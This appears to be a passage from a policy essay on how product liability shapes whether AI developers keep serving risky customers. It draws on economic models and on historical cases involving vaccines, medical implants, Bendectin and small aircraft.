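The cost would reach $100,000 per start-up per year if one start-up in fifty went bankrupt each year and left the developer with a $5 million bill. By the time the developer leaves the health market, it has lost a tenth of its profit, and the start-ups have lost everything they gained from the AI model and whatever they had spent building on it. The developer loses more in dollars, but liability has already wiped out its health profits, so leaving costs it nothing. The economic model leaves out the patients who would have used the products.

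Investment follows the same pattern. The developer keeps improving its general model as long as its other customers cover the cost, whereas the start-ups stop developing products. Galasso and Luo found a similar contrast between patents for implants and patents for the materials that go into them.

A supplier may stop serving risky customers well before l reaches 1. If it has to charge every customer the same price, raising that price to cover the risky customers drives away safe ones. A developer with a single price list would drop the start-ups in the example once each cost it about $51,000. Wealthy developers also attract more suits, because a plaintiff with a weak case will bother to sue only a defendant who could pay a large award. If the risk of being sued grows with the rest of the business, the largest developers should be the first to stop serving risky customers.

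Galasso and Luo considered whether indemnities would solve the problem. A supplier can require its customers to indemnify it or to buy insurance, but the cost reduces the customers' margins and still discourages them from developing products. Writing such contracts with many small buyers is also expensive, and the two sides have to agree on how risky the product is, which is hard just after a disaster.

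The assumption most open to doubt for AI is that there is only one supplier. A start-up that one developer turns away can try another, unless the same lawsuits have alarmed them all. It could also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Galasso and Luo nonetheless name AI as a natural setting for foreclosure, because its harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building on it are start-ups that large claims would bankrupt.

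### When the customer can't pay

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) is relevant to whether a developer should pay for harm caused by a bankrupt customer. It covers products whose buyers injure other people. Its main example is guns, but the buyer could equally be a start-up and the victim one of its users.

Hay and Spier show that buyers alone should be liable if they can pay for the harm they do. A hospital group that has to compensate injured patients will use a model carefully, avoid uses whose risks outweigh their benefits, and pay extra for a safer model. The developer makes the model safe because its customers will pay for safety.

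A start-up that can't pay all the damages it might owe takes too little care, won't pay more for a safer model, and uses the model even where the risk isn't worth it. Making the developer pay the rest of the damages corrects the last two problems, but the start-up still takes too little care. The developer builds in the right amount of safety and raises the price to cover the claims it expects, so start-ups whose products aren't worth the risk don't buy.

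Making a seller pay for the harm its buyers cause can lead to a worse outcome if the seller can't tell dangerous buyers from harmless ones. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine buyers in a hundred do no harm and value it at $12.99. The other one does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If the maker isn't liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys, which is the best outcome because each buyer values the product at more than its cost plus any harm that buyer does. If the maker has to pay for the harm, the average cost per buyer is $13, one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay. They leave, the price rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyers remain.

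Here liability drives out the safe customers, whereas in Galasso and Luo's model it drives out the risky ones. The results differ because the sellers can observe different things. An AI developer can usually tell a health start-up from a company that checks grammar, so it can charge all its health customers more or stop serving them. It will have much more trouble telling which health start-ups are careful. If the careless ones benefit more from the AI model, perhaps because they use it for more things, a higher price will push out the careful ones first.

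Customers also differ in how much they could pay in damages. If the seller can see who has assets, it charges solvent customers only the cost of production and charges the rest a premium to cover the damages it expects to pay on their behalf. If it can't, poor customers would pose as solvent ones to get the lower price. In Hay and Spier's model, sellers respond by offering a version so safe and expensive that only customers who would have to pay damages themselves want it. Solvent customers therefore get more safety than is worth its cost. If most customers are solvent, this waste outweighs the benefits of making the seller liable.

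Hay and Spier assume that buyers can observe how safe a product is, which is optimistic for a small company choosing between AI models. They also leave out legal costs, and they ask where responsibility should stop but do not settle the question. The man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 used fertiliser, diesel fuel from a service station and a rented truck, and they ask whether all three suppliers should have been liable. The same question applies to AI products such as symptom checkers, which can have just as many suppliers.

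Later models divide liability differently. In Guerra, Parisi and Pi's *Liability for robots II*, operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for accidents in which nobody was negligent, which gives it a reason to invest in safety research. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) compared holding developers liable with holding operators liable when an AI states something false. They found that making operators liable can be worthwhile only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

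### Access fees and safety spending

When customers can pay, the price can shift the cost of accidents between them and the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the penalty or the damage to its reputation, and in the basic version of the economic model the provider owes nothing.

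The provider moves first, choosing how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with it over an access fee, adds some safety training of its own, and decides how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data, k is the agency's own, and a is the cost that would remain even after perfect training. The accident costs that training can reduce are b, and β is how quickly they fall as data accumulates. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful for an agency's particular task than the agency's own.

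Each agency has a target level of safety and adds only what the provider's efforts leave it short of. If the provider does more, the agencies do less, but total safety never falls. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency with lower accident costs can take sales from its rivals.

The provider may spend too little on safety because it captures only part of what its customers save. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $600,000 of extra training would save each of ten agencies $100,000 on its own safety work. The training is worth doing because it saves $1 million in all. But if the provider's bargaining power lets it capture half of each agency's saving, its fees rise by only $500,000, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by jointly paying more, but each bargains separately, and only after the provider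 has chosen its spending. With twenty agencies, fees would rise by $1 million and the provider would do the training.

A developer therefore has less reason to make its model safe for a line of business with few customers. It spends more on safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges by use, because a charge on each use makes the agencies sell less and leaves less profit to share. But if the agencies compete fiercely and do no safety training themselves, the developer can spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole.

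An appendix to Tsoy's paper makes the provider liable as well, which affects the incentive to invest in safety training in two opposing ways. Liability makes each preventable accident more expensive, so training saves more. It also makes the whole business less profitable, so the agencies sell less and there is less business for training to protect. The incentive depends on the product of avoidable accident costs and the margin left after unavoidable costs. If liability raises avoidable costs by 20% and cuts the margin by 10%, the product rises by 8% and so does the incentive. If it cuts the margin by 30% instead, both fall by 16%.

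The effect of lawsuits depends on whether the provider can prevent them. Suits over dangerous medical answers would probably lead to more training. Suits like those against DuPont, which the supplier wins but still has to defend, mostly add costs that training can't remove.

Tsoy also considers a law that only shifts part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider. The provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's profits or safety spending change. In Galasso and Luo, a supplier's liability can close down a whole line of business, but the results differ because Tsoy's agencies always pay what they owe. When a bankrupt start-up would have left damages unpaid, making the developer pay them adds a new cost that the two companies can't cancel out through the fee.

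Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, such as a single disaster that could ruin the provider, and covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The main analysis treats the agencies as identical, so it can't show which of them a provider would drop. It also assumes that adopting AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out. Adding rival providers lowers the fees but leaves safety spending unchanged, as long as switching is costly. A firm that uses an open-weight model instead generally ends up less safe, because it doesn't benefit from the provider's training. The same would presumably be true of a start-up that turned to one after a developer refused to serve it.

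For AI that could help someone carry out an attack, the timing of release matters as well as the price. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a period during which defenders have access and attackers don't. Depending on the circumstances, the best combination of liability and timing involves withholding the system, releasing it to everyone at once, or releasing it in stages, so that some customers get access before others.

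### Safety rules that backfire

Instead of relying on lawsuits, a regulator could set a minimum level of safety, but it would have to decide which company must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one use. The two first agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

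Without regulation, they split the revenue evenly. The developer takes safety to 0.25, the specialist takes it to 0.50, and each earns 0.1875.

The product's safety level is already slightly above 0.49, but a rule requiring the specialist to reach 0.49 makes the product less safe. If the developer and specialist split revenue evenly, the developer would now do no safety work, because the specialist would still find it just worthwhile to reach 0.49 alone. To keep the developer contributing, they agree to give it about 88% of the revenue. The developer then raises safety to 0.245, the lowest level at which the specialist doesn't give up, and the specialist raises it to 0.49. The developer's profit almost doubles, to 0.37, and the specialist's falls to zero.

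If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both earn more than with no rule because each can now rely on the other to do its part. Without the rule, the specialist would gain by providing less.

Laufer and colleagues proved that a weak rule on the specialist alone can reduce safety in every game of this simple kind, provided the two companies share the revenue. The reduction in their example is very small, though, and it doesn't occur in Tsoy's model. In that model, a minimum safety standard below the agencies' existing level changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety unless it is so strict that firms give up on AI. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the lack of downstream competition in the earlier model. The companies in Laufer and colleagues' game also settle their shares before the developer does its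 safety work, while those in Tsoy's bargain afterwards. Tsoy's order better fits a customer choosing a finished model, while the other may fit a long contract that covers versions not yet trained.

The standard of reasonable care in negligence law works somewhat like a regulatory minimum. If courts demanded care only from the companies that deploy AI, developers might do less safety work and take a larger share of their customers' profits. Some small customers would then give up deploying AI, even though no developer had refused to serve them.

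### Which business customers developers would keep

These models suggest that developers who can check their customers' finances cheaply would sort customers by wealth as well as by line of business.

| Business customer | Likely treatment | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Large company with ample assets | Kept at the ordinary price | It pays for the harm it does |
| Small firm in a low-risk line | Kept | The developer can tell that the line is low-risk |
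| Small, insured firm in a high-risk line | Kept, at a higher total cost | The firm still makes a profit after paying the premium |
| Small, uninsured firm in a high-risk line | Dropped, or charged too much to stay | It has no assets to back an indemnity |

If a hospital group and a start-up offered the same kind of symptom checker, the developer would keep the hospital group as a customer and drop the start-up, even though the start-up's product might be safer. On Hay and Spier's account, however, the hospital group has more reason to be careful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that once firms that deploy AI have to pay for its failures, their success depends on having enough capital to absorb the cost and reliable data for checking the AI's work.

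The prediction also assumes that the developer has enough money to worry about claims. A developer that is itself judgment-proof would keep the uninsured start-up as a customer, for the same reason that it would keep serving teenagers. If developers drop a whole line of business, including customers with ample assets and insurance, then either checking each customer costs too much or the developers are responding to something other than the risk of having to pay claims against their customers, such as regulation or fear for their reputation.

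## Statistical studies of vaccines, drugs and medical implants

Lawsuits and new laws have sharply changed liability for some medical products but not for similar ones, so researchers can estimate how liability affects supply by comparing the two. Several use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an outcome, such as the number of patents, in a group affected by an event and subtracts the change over the same years in a similar, unaffected group. The result estimates the event's effect if the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

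### How courts widened vaccine makers' liability

Many healthy children receive vaccines, and a very small number suffer a serious reaction. When American courts adopted strict product liability in the 1960s, the legal guide most of them followed, the *Second Restatement of Torts*, made an exception for such products. A maker was not liable for the side effects of a properly made vaccine if it gave a proper warning, and for prescription medicines, warning the doctor was normally enough.

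The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) describes how three appeals court rulings on oral polio vaccine eroded this protection. The vaccine contained live virus, which in rare cases caused the disease. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a 39-year-old man caught polio after taking a dose at a mass clinic that a Wyeth sales representative had helped run. The package insert mentioned the risk to adults, but nobody told him about it. The court held that when no doctor weighs the risk for each patient, the maker must make sure the warning reaches the patient.

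In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Wyeth had only shipped the vaccine to the Texas health department, with a warning in the package. A girl caught polio after a dose at a county clinic, and the court held Wyeth liable because nobody had warned her parents. It presumed that they would have acted on a warning, perhaps by asking for the injected killed-virus vaccine first. But no American company made the injected vaccine between 1968 and 1975, and polio was already spreading in the area. Three years later, *Givens v. Lederle* extended the rule to a vaccine that a paediatrician gave in his office. The National Research Council wrote that a sceptical reader might conclude that makers were now liable for all the damage a vaccine caused, though the Council was unsure how many other courts would follow.

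An AI developer that plans to reach the public through pharmacies or schools may hope that an intermediary with professional knowledge will take over the duty to warn, as doctors do for drug makers. But an automated help desk is more like a mass vaccination clinic, because nobody there advises each person. Under the reasoning in *Davis* and *Reyes*, a court could hold the developer responsible if its customer never passed on a warning.

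### Vaccine prices and the departure of makers

In the 1980s the suits centred on the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP), which parents blamed for brain damage. Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*, report that suits against three of its makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984, while the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. The vaccine's price also rose steeply, and Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, attributed most of the increase to the cost of litigation.

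Priest argued that liability is insurance bundled into the price. If so, parents who paid more for the vaccine were also buying insurance, and had they valued it, they would have kept buying the vaccine almost as readily as before. By one estimate, they didn't value it at all. Demand for immunisation did not increase with the added cover and may have fallen. By 1985, about a million fewer children were properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines because of the change in liability.

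Fear of the vaccine, as well as its price, probably kept some of the million children from getting their doses. In 1982 a widely shown television documentary blamed the whooping-cough component of DTP for severe injuries, and frightened parents may refuse a vaccine even when it is free. The federal government was also buying 30 to 40 percent of DTP doses for poorer children during the 1980s, so many families never faced the higher price. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the fear from that of the lawsuits, because each increased the other.

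The number of makers also fell. By 1986, according to Kim and colleagues, the American market had one maker of polio vaccine, one of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and two of DTP. *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011) attributes most of this decline to fixed costs and competition rather than to lawsuits. Running a vaccine plant to the regulator's standard costs a great deal however much it produces, while each extra dose costs very little.

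Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant costs $20 million a year, each dose costs another $1 to make, and the country needs 10 million doses a year. A single maker breaks even at $3 a dose. Two makers who split the market equally each need $5 a dose. But once a maker has paid for its plant, any price above $1 is better than losing the contract, since unsold vaccine soon expires. Each undercuts the other until neither covers its costs, and eventually one leaves.

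Danzon and Pereira collected all 241 vaccine licences granted in the United States from 1901 to 2003, of which 179 had ended. They estimated the chance that a licence still in force would end in a given year. A vaccine with no competitor was less than half as likely to disappear as one with competitors, and each additional maker of the same vaccine raised the chance by about 3 percent. An official recommendation that every child should have the vaccine cut the chance by 60 percent.

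The timing also counts against the DTP suits as the main cause. Between 1977 and 1981, before most of those suits, five licence holders gave up 52 licences, and four of the five left the vaccine business. Liability in general could still have contributed, since *Reyes* dates from 1974 and insurers raised the price of liability cover in the middle of that decade. The timing is also not entirely certain. Danzon and Pereira say in one passage that three of the four whooping-cough vaccine makers left during the earlier wave, and in another that they left after the litigation of the 1980s.

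Exits were much rarer before 1966 than afterwards. Strict liability is one possible cause, but Congress had also given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stricter standards to enforce in 1962, and the federal government began buying vaccines in bulk in 1966. Danzon and Pereira acknowledge that they can't separate the three causes. Their clearest evidence that makers will leave without a wave of lawsuits comes from flu vaccine. Parkedale left that market in 2000 and Wyeth in 2002, both after the FDA had found breaches of manufacturing standards. Parkedale wrote off about $45 million rather than upgrade its plant.

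The two explanations are compatible. Competition lowers a seller's margin and lawsuits raise its expected costs, so the same suit can drive out a company with three rivals but leave a monopolist in business. Consumer chatbots have a cost structure similar to that of vaccines, since training is very expensive and each extra user adds little cost. But chatbots differ from one another more than two brands of DTP vaccine did, which should weaken price competition.

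### The 1986 compensation law

Congress responded to the shortage of makers with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which took full effect in 1988. Families who believe a covered vaccine injured their child claim compensation from a federal programme, without having to prove that anyone was careless. Makers are immune from suits over unavoidable injuries, but families can still sue them for negligence or wilful misconduct. The act therefore combines a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a firm from some claims if it meets set conditions, with a separate way of paying the injured.

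A tax on each dose pays for the awards. From 1988 to 1992 the tax was $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for the children's vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus alone, so nearly all the tax on DTP was for the whooping-cough component. Parents who bought the safer vaccine did not subsidise those who bought the riskier one, which avoided the problem Priest described in ordinary product liability.

Kim and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare the output of four vaccines covered by the programme with that of vaccines outside it from 1980 to 1995. They found that the act led to a significant increase. They also studied how demand rose when Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, was extended to hepatitis B vaccine in 1984 and fully to flu vaccine in 1993. The effect on output was three to six times as large as the act's. Clinical trials of new vaccines also increased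 when Medicare paid for more doses, but after the liability law they increased only in markets with a single company.

The comparison has weaknesses. A measles epidemic from 1989 to 1991 gave health officials a strong reason to vaccinate more children, so output of measles vaccine, one of the four in the covered group, might have risen anyway. Output can also rise without more firms making vaccines. Danzon and Pereira found no significant effect of the compensation programme on firms' exits from the market. By 2002 five firms produced almost all routine childhood vaccines in the United States, and five of the eight recommended vaccines had a single supplier. The act may have persuaded the last makers to stay, but with so few left, this would be hard to detect statistically.

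A no-fault scheme would be much harder to run for chatbots than for vaccines. Researchers can compare children who have had a vaccine with children who haven't and list the reactions it is known to cause, but nobody has a similar list of the harms caused by conversations. Congress also had a reason to rescue the supply of DTP that it wouldn't have for an app that plays invented characters, because vaccination also protects unvaccinated people.

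### When DuPont stopped selling to implant makers

The evidence on medical implants is stronger, because suppliers were the ones sued while the damage showed up among their customers. After the jaw-implant maker Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, its patients sued DuPont. In January 1993, DuPont wrote to the companies that bought its materials for implants. It blamed "unpredictable and excessive costs" for a new policy that included "a very strong presumption against sales to customers making permanent implants". It would phase out those sales by the end of January 1994. Makers of temporary implants could still buy, but only directly from DuPont and under a contract that managed DuPont's risk. Its policy for other medical devices did not change.

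DuPont decided whether to supply a customer based on how the device would be used, which was easy to check, regardless of how careful the customer was. In an industry survey that Galasso and Luo cite, about 60 percent of other suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers and gave fear of product liability suits as the main reason. Many of the rest demanded strong indemnities, along with proof that the buyer had the insurance and assets to honour them. The suppliers had little revenue to lose by refusing, because implants brought in only about 0.005 percent as much as their other markets for the same polymers.

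To measure the effect on invention, Galasso and Luo sorted American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into about 2,700 narrow technical categories. They compared categories in which at least 80 percent of the patents concerned implants with all other device categories. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the failures had happened, so that a loss of confidence in those two products wouldn't drive the result.

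Patenting in implants and in other devices moved in parallel until 1990. After that, the average implant category produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 it would have produced had it kept pace with other devices, a fall of 36 percent. This estimate comes from a 2019 draft. The online appendix to Galasso and Luo's published 2022 article gives similar estimates, from 0.43 to 0.61 fewer patents a year, depending on which categories they count as implants and which they drop.

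New products fell as well as patents. FDA applications for implants in the highest-risk class of device dropped by about half compared with other devices in that class. The six largest patent holders were less affected than smaller ones, perhaps because they could afford the indemnities or find a supplier abroad. The suppliers' own patents on the polymers did not decline, even at DuPont, which is what the foreclosure model predicts.

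Lower demand or implant makers' own fear of lawsuits could also have caused the fall, as could a 1990 law that required makers to track permanent implants after selling them. To separate these causes from the loss of materials, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign companies that sold implants in the United States. Both groups faced the same patients, courts and regulators, but the foreign companies could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers who had little to fear from American lawsuits. Implant patents by American companies fell by 0.34 a year more than those by foreign companies. Hospital records also showed no sign that surgeons were performing fewer implant operations.

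The timing is harder to explain, because implant patents started to fall in 1990, two years before Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying permanent implants and three years before DuPont began its phase-out. The early decline was only about a quarter of the total decline by 1995, so most of the decline came after suppliers had begun to leave. The rest must reflect inventors who saw the shortage coming, or some other cause, such as implant makers' fear of being sued themselves.

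Patents also don't measure safety. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from missing hip and knee implants, pacemakers and heart catheters at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not fully subtract the harm from injuries those devices would have caused. Jaw implants seemed successful until patients' bones began to dissolve, and some of the missing devices might also have proved harmful.

### The 1998 exemption for suppliers

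Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998 to bring the suppliers back. It exempts companies that supply raw materials or components for implants from liability, as long as they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material isn't defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss it from a case early, before it runs up large legal bills. A 2016 review found five cases in which suppliers had invoked the act, and the suppliers had won all five.

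Implant patents recovered slowly. In Galasso and Luo's year-by-year estimates, the gap in patenting between implants and other devices stayed about the same until the end of the 1990s, began to close in 2000 and had gone by 2002. Implant patents never rose above their earlier trend to make up for the shortfall, so the inventions missing from the 1990s seem to have been lost rather than delayed.

This sequence is the best evidence in medicine that liability affects who gets served. Invention fell when the suppliers' exposure rose and recovered after Congress removed it, while the patients, surgeons and regulators stayed the same. But the recovery came some years after the act, and the statistical evidence for the recovery is weaker than for the decline. By then implant makers had also found other materials and offered their suppliers better indemnities. The study tracks the customers' patents,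 so it doesn't show whether DuPont went back to selling materials for implants.

An AI developer is in a similar position to DuPont, but two differences should make it less likely to abandon a whole line of business. DuPont made a few thousand dollars in total from jaw implants, whereas medicine could be one of a developer's larger markets. DuPont also could not track what happened to its material, while a developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how each customer uses it and cut off individual customers. DuPont's case is therefore a better guide to small, troublesome lines of business, such as companion apps for teenagers, than to health care as a whole.

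### Lawsuits against the makers of devices

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against companies that made the products in question. They followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 and matched large groups of federal product liability suits to the companies' applications to the FDA to sell new devices. Suits lasted about seven years on average. During that time, a defendant was about 40 percent less likely to submit an application in the device category involved in the suits. Other companies in the same category also submitted fewer applications, but the drop was smaller.

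Applications in other categories did not fall, even where the technology was closely related, and the companies did not patent less. New devices returned soon after the litigation ended. The companies may have paused partly because plaintiffs can sometimes use a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective. They may also have preferred to wait until the courts made clear what standard of safety they expected.

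Companies with failing products might have introduced fewer new devices even if nobody had sued them, so Galasso and Luo looked for differences in litigation that were unrelated to the quality of the devices. They found two sources of such differences. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept injury reports for about 100 categories of device in a database that the public couldn't see, so people had little chance to learn of patterns they could sue over. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal law takes precedence over state liability law for devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, and suits against such devices then fell. Estimates based only on these two sources of variation again linked litigation to fewer new devices.

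The lawsuits also seem to have made devices safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported for devices introduced during and after litigation than for earlier ones, and patents mentioned safety more often. These results are consistent with the implant study. Device makers depended on the products at issue, so they paused and came back with better ones, whereas DuPont could give up a line of business that was negligible to it.

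The sample includes only large companies, so it omits start-ups that would go bankrupt in the first year of a seven-year lawsuit, and only 16 of the 45 companies faced such litigation. Chatbot developers also don't need the FDA's permission to change a product, so a pause in new versions would probably be shorter. Still, the contrast with DuPont fits the economic models, in which a seller repairs a product for profitable users and stops serving unprofitable ones.

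### Pregnant women and drug trials

Drug companies openly exclude pregnant women from most clinical trials, and they usually stop giving the drug to participants who become pregnant. This practice is largely a response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies around 1960, after doctors in many countries had given it to pregnant women. In 1977 the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of most early trials. It reversed that advice in 1993, but most companies still exclude women who are already pregnant.

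Liability gives drug companies a reason to leave pregnant women out of trials. About three babies in a hundred have a major birth defect, whether or not their mothers took any medicine. A company that gave a new drug to 500 pregnant women would therefore expect about 15 such births even if the drug were harmless, and each family could blame the trial. If the company runs no trial, the label says only that nobody has studied the drug in pregnancy. Doctors prescribe it to pregnant women anyway, because pregnant women also get infections, depression and high blood pressure. Any harm is then scattered across the country, and families have trouble tracing it to the drug.

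In 2024 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported on real and perceived liability in research with pregnant and breastfeeding women. It found few lawsuits over such research and concluded that companies' fears exceeded the risk that the record showed. It also stressed that excluding these women from trials moves the danger from a supervised setting to ordinary medical practice, where patients and their doctors have to guess at the risks.

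The small number of lawsuits offers limited reassurance, because companies have run so few trials in pregnant women that could have led to a lawsuit. Liability is only one of several reasons for the shortage of trials. Ethics committees hesitate to approve research that could injure a fetus, federal rules add special conditions, and pregnancy changes how the body handles a drug, which makes trials larger and more expensive. No statistical study has separated these causes as the implant study separated the loss of materials from lower demand.

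Even so, the exclusion of pregnant women is the closest medical parallel to an age gate. In both cases the seller formally turns away a class of people whose injuries would cost it most, and many of them use the product anyway. A developer that officially has no users under eighteen has little reason to study how its chatbot treats them, and such a study could be used as evidence that it knew they were there. However, a developer can test its chatbot on simulated conversations with teenagers without putting any child at risk, while a drug company can learn about pregnancy only by exposing some pregnant women to the drug. Teenagers may also have less help, since a pregnant woman usually has a doctor to consult about the drug and a fifteen-year-old using a chatbot may have nobody to ask.

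### The withdrawal of Bendectin

The American company Merrell began selling Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, in 1956, and millions of women took it. In the late 1970s, families began to sue over birth defects. Most studies found no link with the drug, and an FDA advisory panel agreed in 1980, but the suits continued. The company, by then called Merrell Dow, stopped making the pill in 1983, citing the cost of litigation and insurance.

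There were so many claims because many women who took Bendectin would have had babies with birth defects even if the drug was harmless. If one pregnant woman in ten took it, at a time when about 3.6 million babies were born in the United States each year, a defect rate of 3 percent would mean more than 10,000 such births a year. Merrell Dow eventually won nearly all the cases. One of them, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, reached the Supreme Court in 1993, ten years after the drug left the American market, and produced the rules that federal judges still use to screen scientific testimony.

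The FDA confirmed in 1999 that the company had withdrawn Bendectin for reasons other than safety or effectiveness. Even so, no company brought a pill with the same two active ingredients back to American pharmacies until 2013, when the FDA approved Diclegis. In the meantime, hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy had risen, and the rate of birth defects had not fallen, as it would have if Bendectin had been causing them.

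Bendectin might have been withdrawn even without the lawsuits, because it was an old, cheap drug that a modest fall in profit could have ended, and the publicity had frightened doctors and patients. But evidence from Canada suggests that the lawsuits mattered. The same combination stayed on sale there throughout, with the same scientific evidence and much of the same news coverage, but in a legal system where juries seldom decide injury cases and damages are lower. This comparison of two countries is weaker evidence than a difference-in-differences study would be, but it is consistent with the implant evidence.

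Chatbot developers face a similar problem. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will harm themselves soon after a conversation whatever the chatbot wrote, and their families will reasonably want to know whether it played a part. Nobody could tell by examining a child whether Bendectin had caused a defect, so those cases depended on population statistics. With a chatbot, a jury can read the transcript and see whether it encouraged a suicide or repeatedly urged the user to call for help. Developers should therefore find it easier than Merrell Dow did to defend themselves without giving up the product if their chatbot responded well, and harder if it responded badly.

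Merrell Dow also could not keep only its safer customers, because every woman who took the pill was pregnant. It could either sell to pregnant women or leave the market, whereas a chatbot developer can turn away teenagers and keep its adult users.

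## Statistical studies and cases of small aircraft and cars

Makers of small aircraft, unlike Merrell Dow, could give up their riskiest customers and keep the others. In 1978 American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft, meaning civil aircraft not flown by commercial airlines. In 1994 they shipped 928, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Most of the decline was in piston planes, the small propeller planes that private pilots and flying schools use. Businesses buy most of the jets, and professional pilots usually fly them.

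### Why Cessna stopped making piston planes

Suits over crashes became more common after California's Supreme Court adopted strict product liability in 1963 and other states followed. A study for the manufacturers' trade association estimated that the industry's payouts and legal expenses rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. In 1986 Cessna, which had been the world's largest maker of piston planes, closed its single-engine lines but kept building business jets. Its chief executive later called unlimited exposure to litigation "the sole reason" for the closure (Rodriguez 2005, *Tort Reform & GARA*).

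*Rhetoric and Reality* (Tarry and Truitt, 1995) gives a more complicated account. Most crashes, and so most suits, involved single-engine planes, which also earned the smallest profits. By concentrating on business aircraft, manufacturers reduced their exposure to lawsuits and earned more on each sale. The total value of their sales rose even as the number of planes sold collapsed.

Liability therefore probably contributed to sellers' shift from private to business buyers, but nobody has measured by how much. The economic models predict that a seller facing lawsuits would drop its lowest-margin line first, but it might also do so for ordinary commercial reasons.

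The best-known figure that small-aircraft makers used to explain their falling sales overstated the effect of lawsuits, because the fall in sales itself inflated the figure. In 1987 the three largest makers said that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. Tarry and Truitt show how a company could reach such a number. If it pays $20 million a year for liability insurance and builds 200 planes, it reports a cost of $100,000 per plane, although the insurance also covers 100,000 planes already in service. If it built 2,000 planes for the same premium, the figure would be $10,000.

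Small planes fly for decades, and at the time a maker could be sued over any plane it had ever built. Closing a production line didn't end those suits, and Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits during the eight years it made no piston planes. Only the prospect of suits over new planes gave Cessna a direct reason to stop making them.

Lawsuits over old planes could still have affected the decision indirectly, by using up cash and alarming insurers. Piper, the third large maker alongside Cessna and Beech, went bankrupt in 1991. Potential buyers held back because they couldn't value its future liabilities, according to a participant in AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024). An AI developer that hosts its own models has less of this problem, because it can switch off an old version.

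### Other explanations for the slump

AIN reports shipments of about 2,500 aircraft in 1985, so roughly nine-tenths of the fall in shipments came before Cessna closed its production lines. Tarry and Truitt blame overproduction in the late 1970s for much of the fall. High inflation led dealers to buy planes in the hope of reselling them at a profit. Flying schools also ordered more planes because veterans were rushing to use training subsidies they expected to end.

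Fuel prices jumped in 1979, the interest rate that banks charge their best customers reached 19 percent in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982. Thousands of nearly new planes were available second-hand. Production had also fallen before lawsuits became a serious problem, from nearly 16,000 planes in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970. Tarry and Truitt conclude that lawsuits made the later slump deeper and perhaps longer, but did not cause most of it.

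In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) estimate that rising liability expenses cut sales of new aircraft by 90 percent, and that the fleet aged as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. They measured the effect of an ageing fleet on accidents, but it is hard to accept that liability caused nearly the whole fall in sales, because a recession, a fuel shock and a glut came at the same time.

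Nelson and Drews also found that higher prices led some pilots to buy homebuilt planes, which have more accidents. According to GAO, more kit planes than planes from the traditional makers were newly registered as single-engine aircraft from 1989 to 1992. Many of the private pilots whom Cessna stopped supplying therefore kept flying, in older or home-assembled aircraft.

### The 1994 law

Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. It ends a manufacturer's liability for an accident that happens more than 18 years after the plane's first delivery, if the plane has fewer than 20 seats and isn't in scheduled passenger service. Each new part starts its own 18-year period. The limit doesn't apply if the manufacturer misled the regulator about a danger, or to claims by people on the ground, claims by patients on emergency flights or claims under a written warranty.

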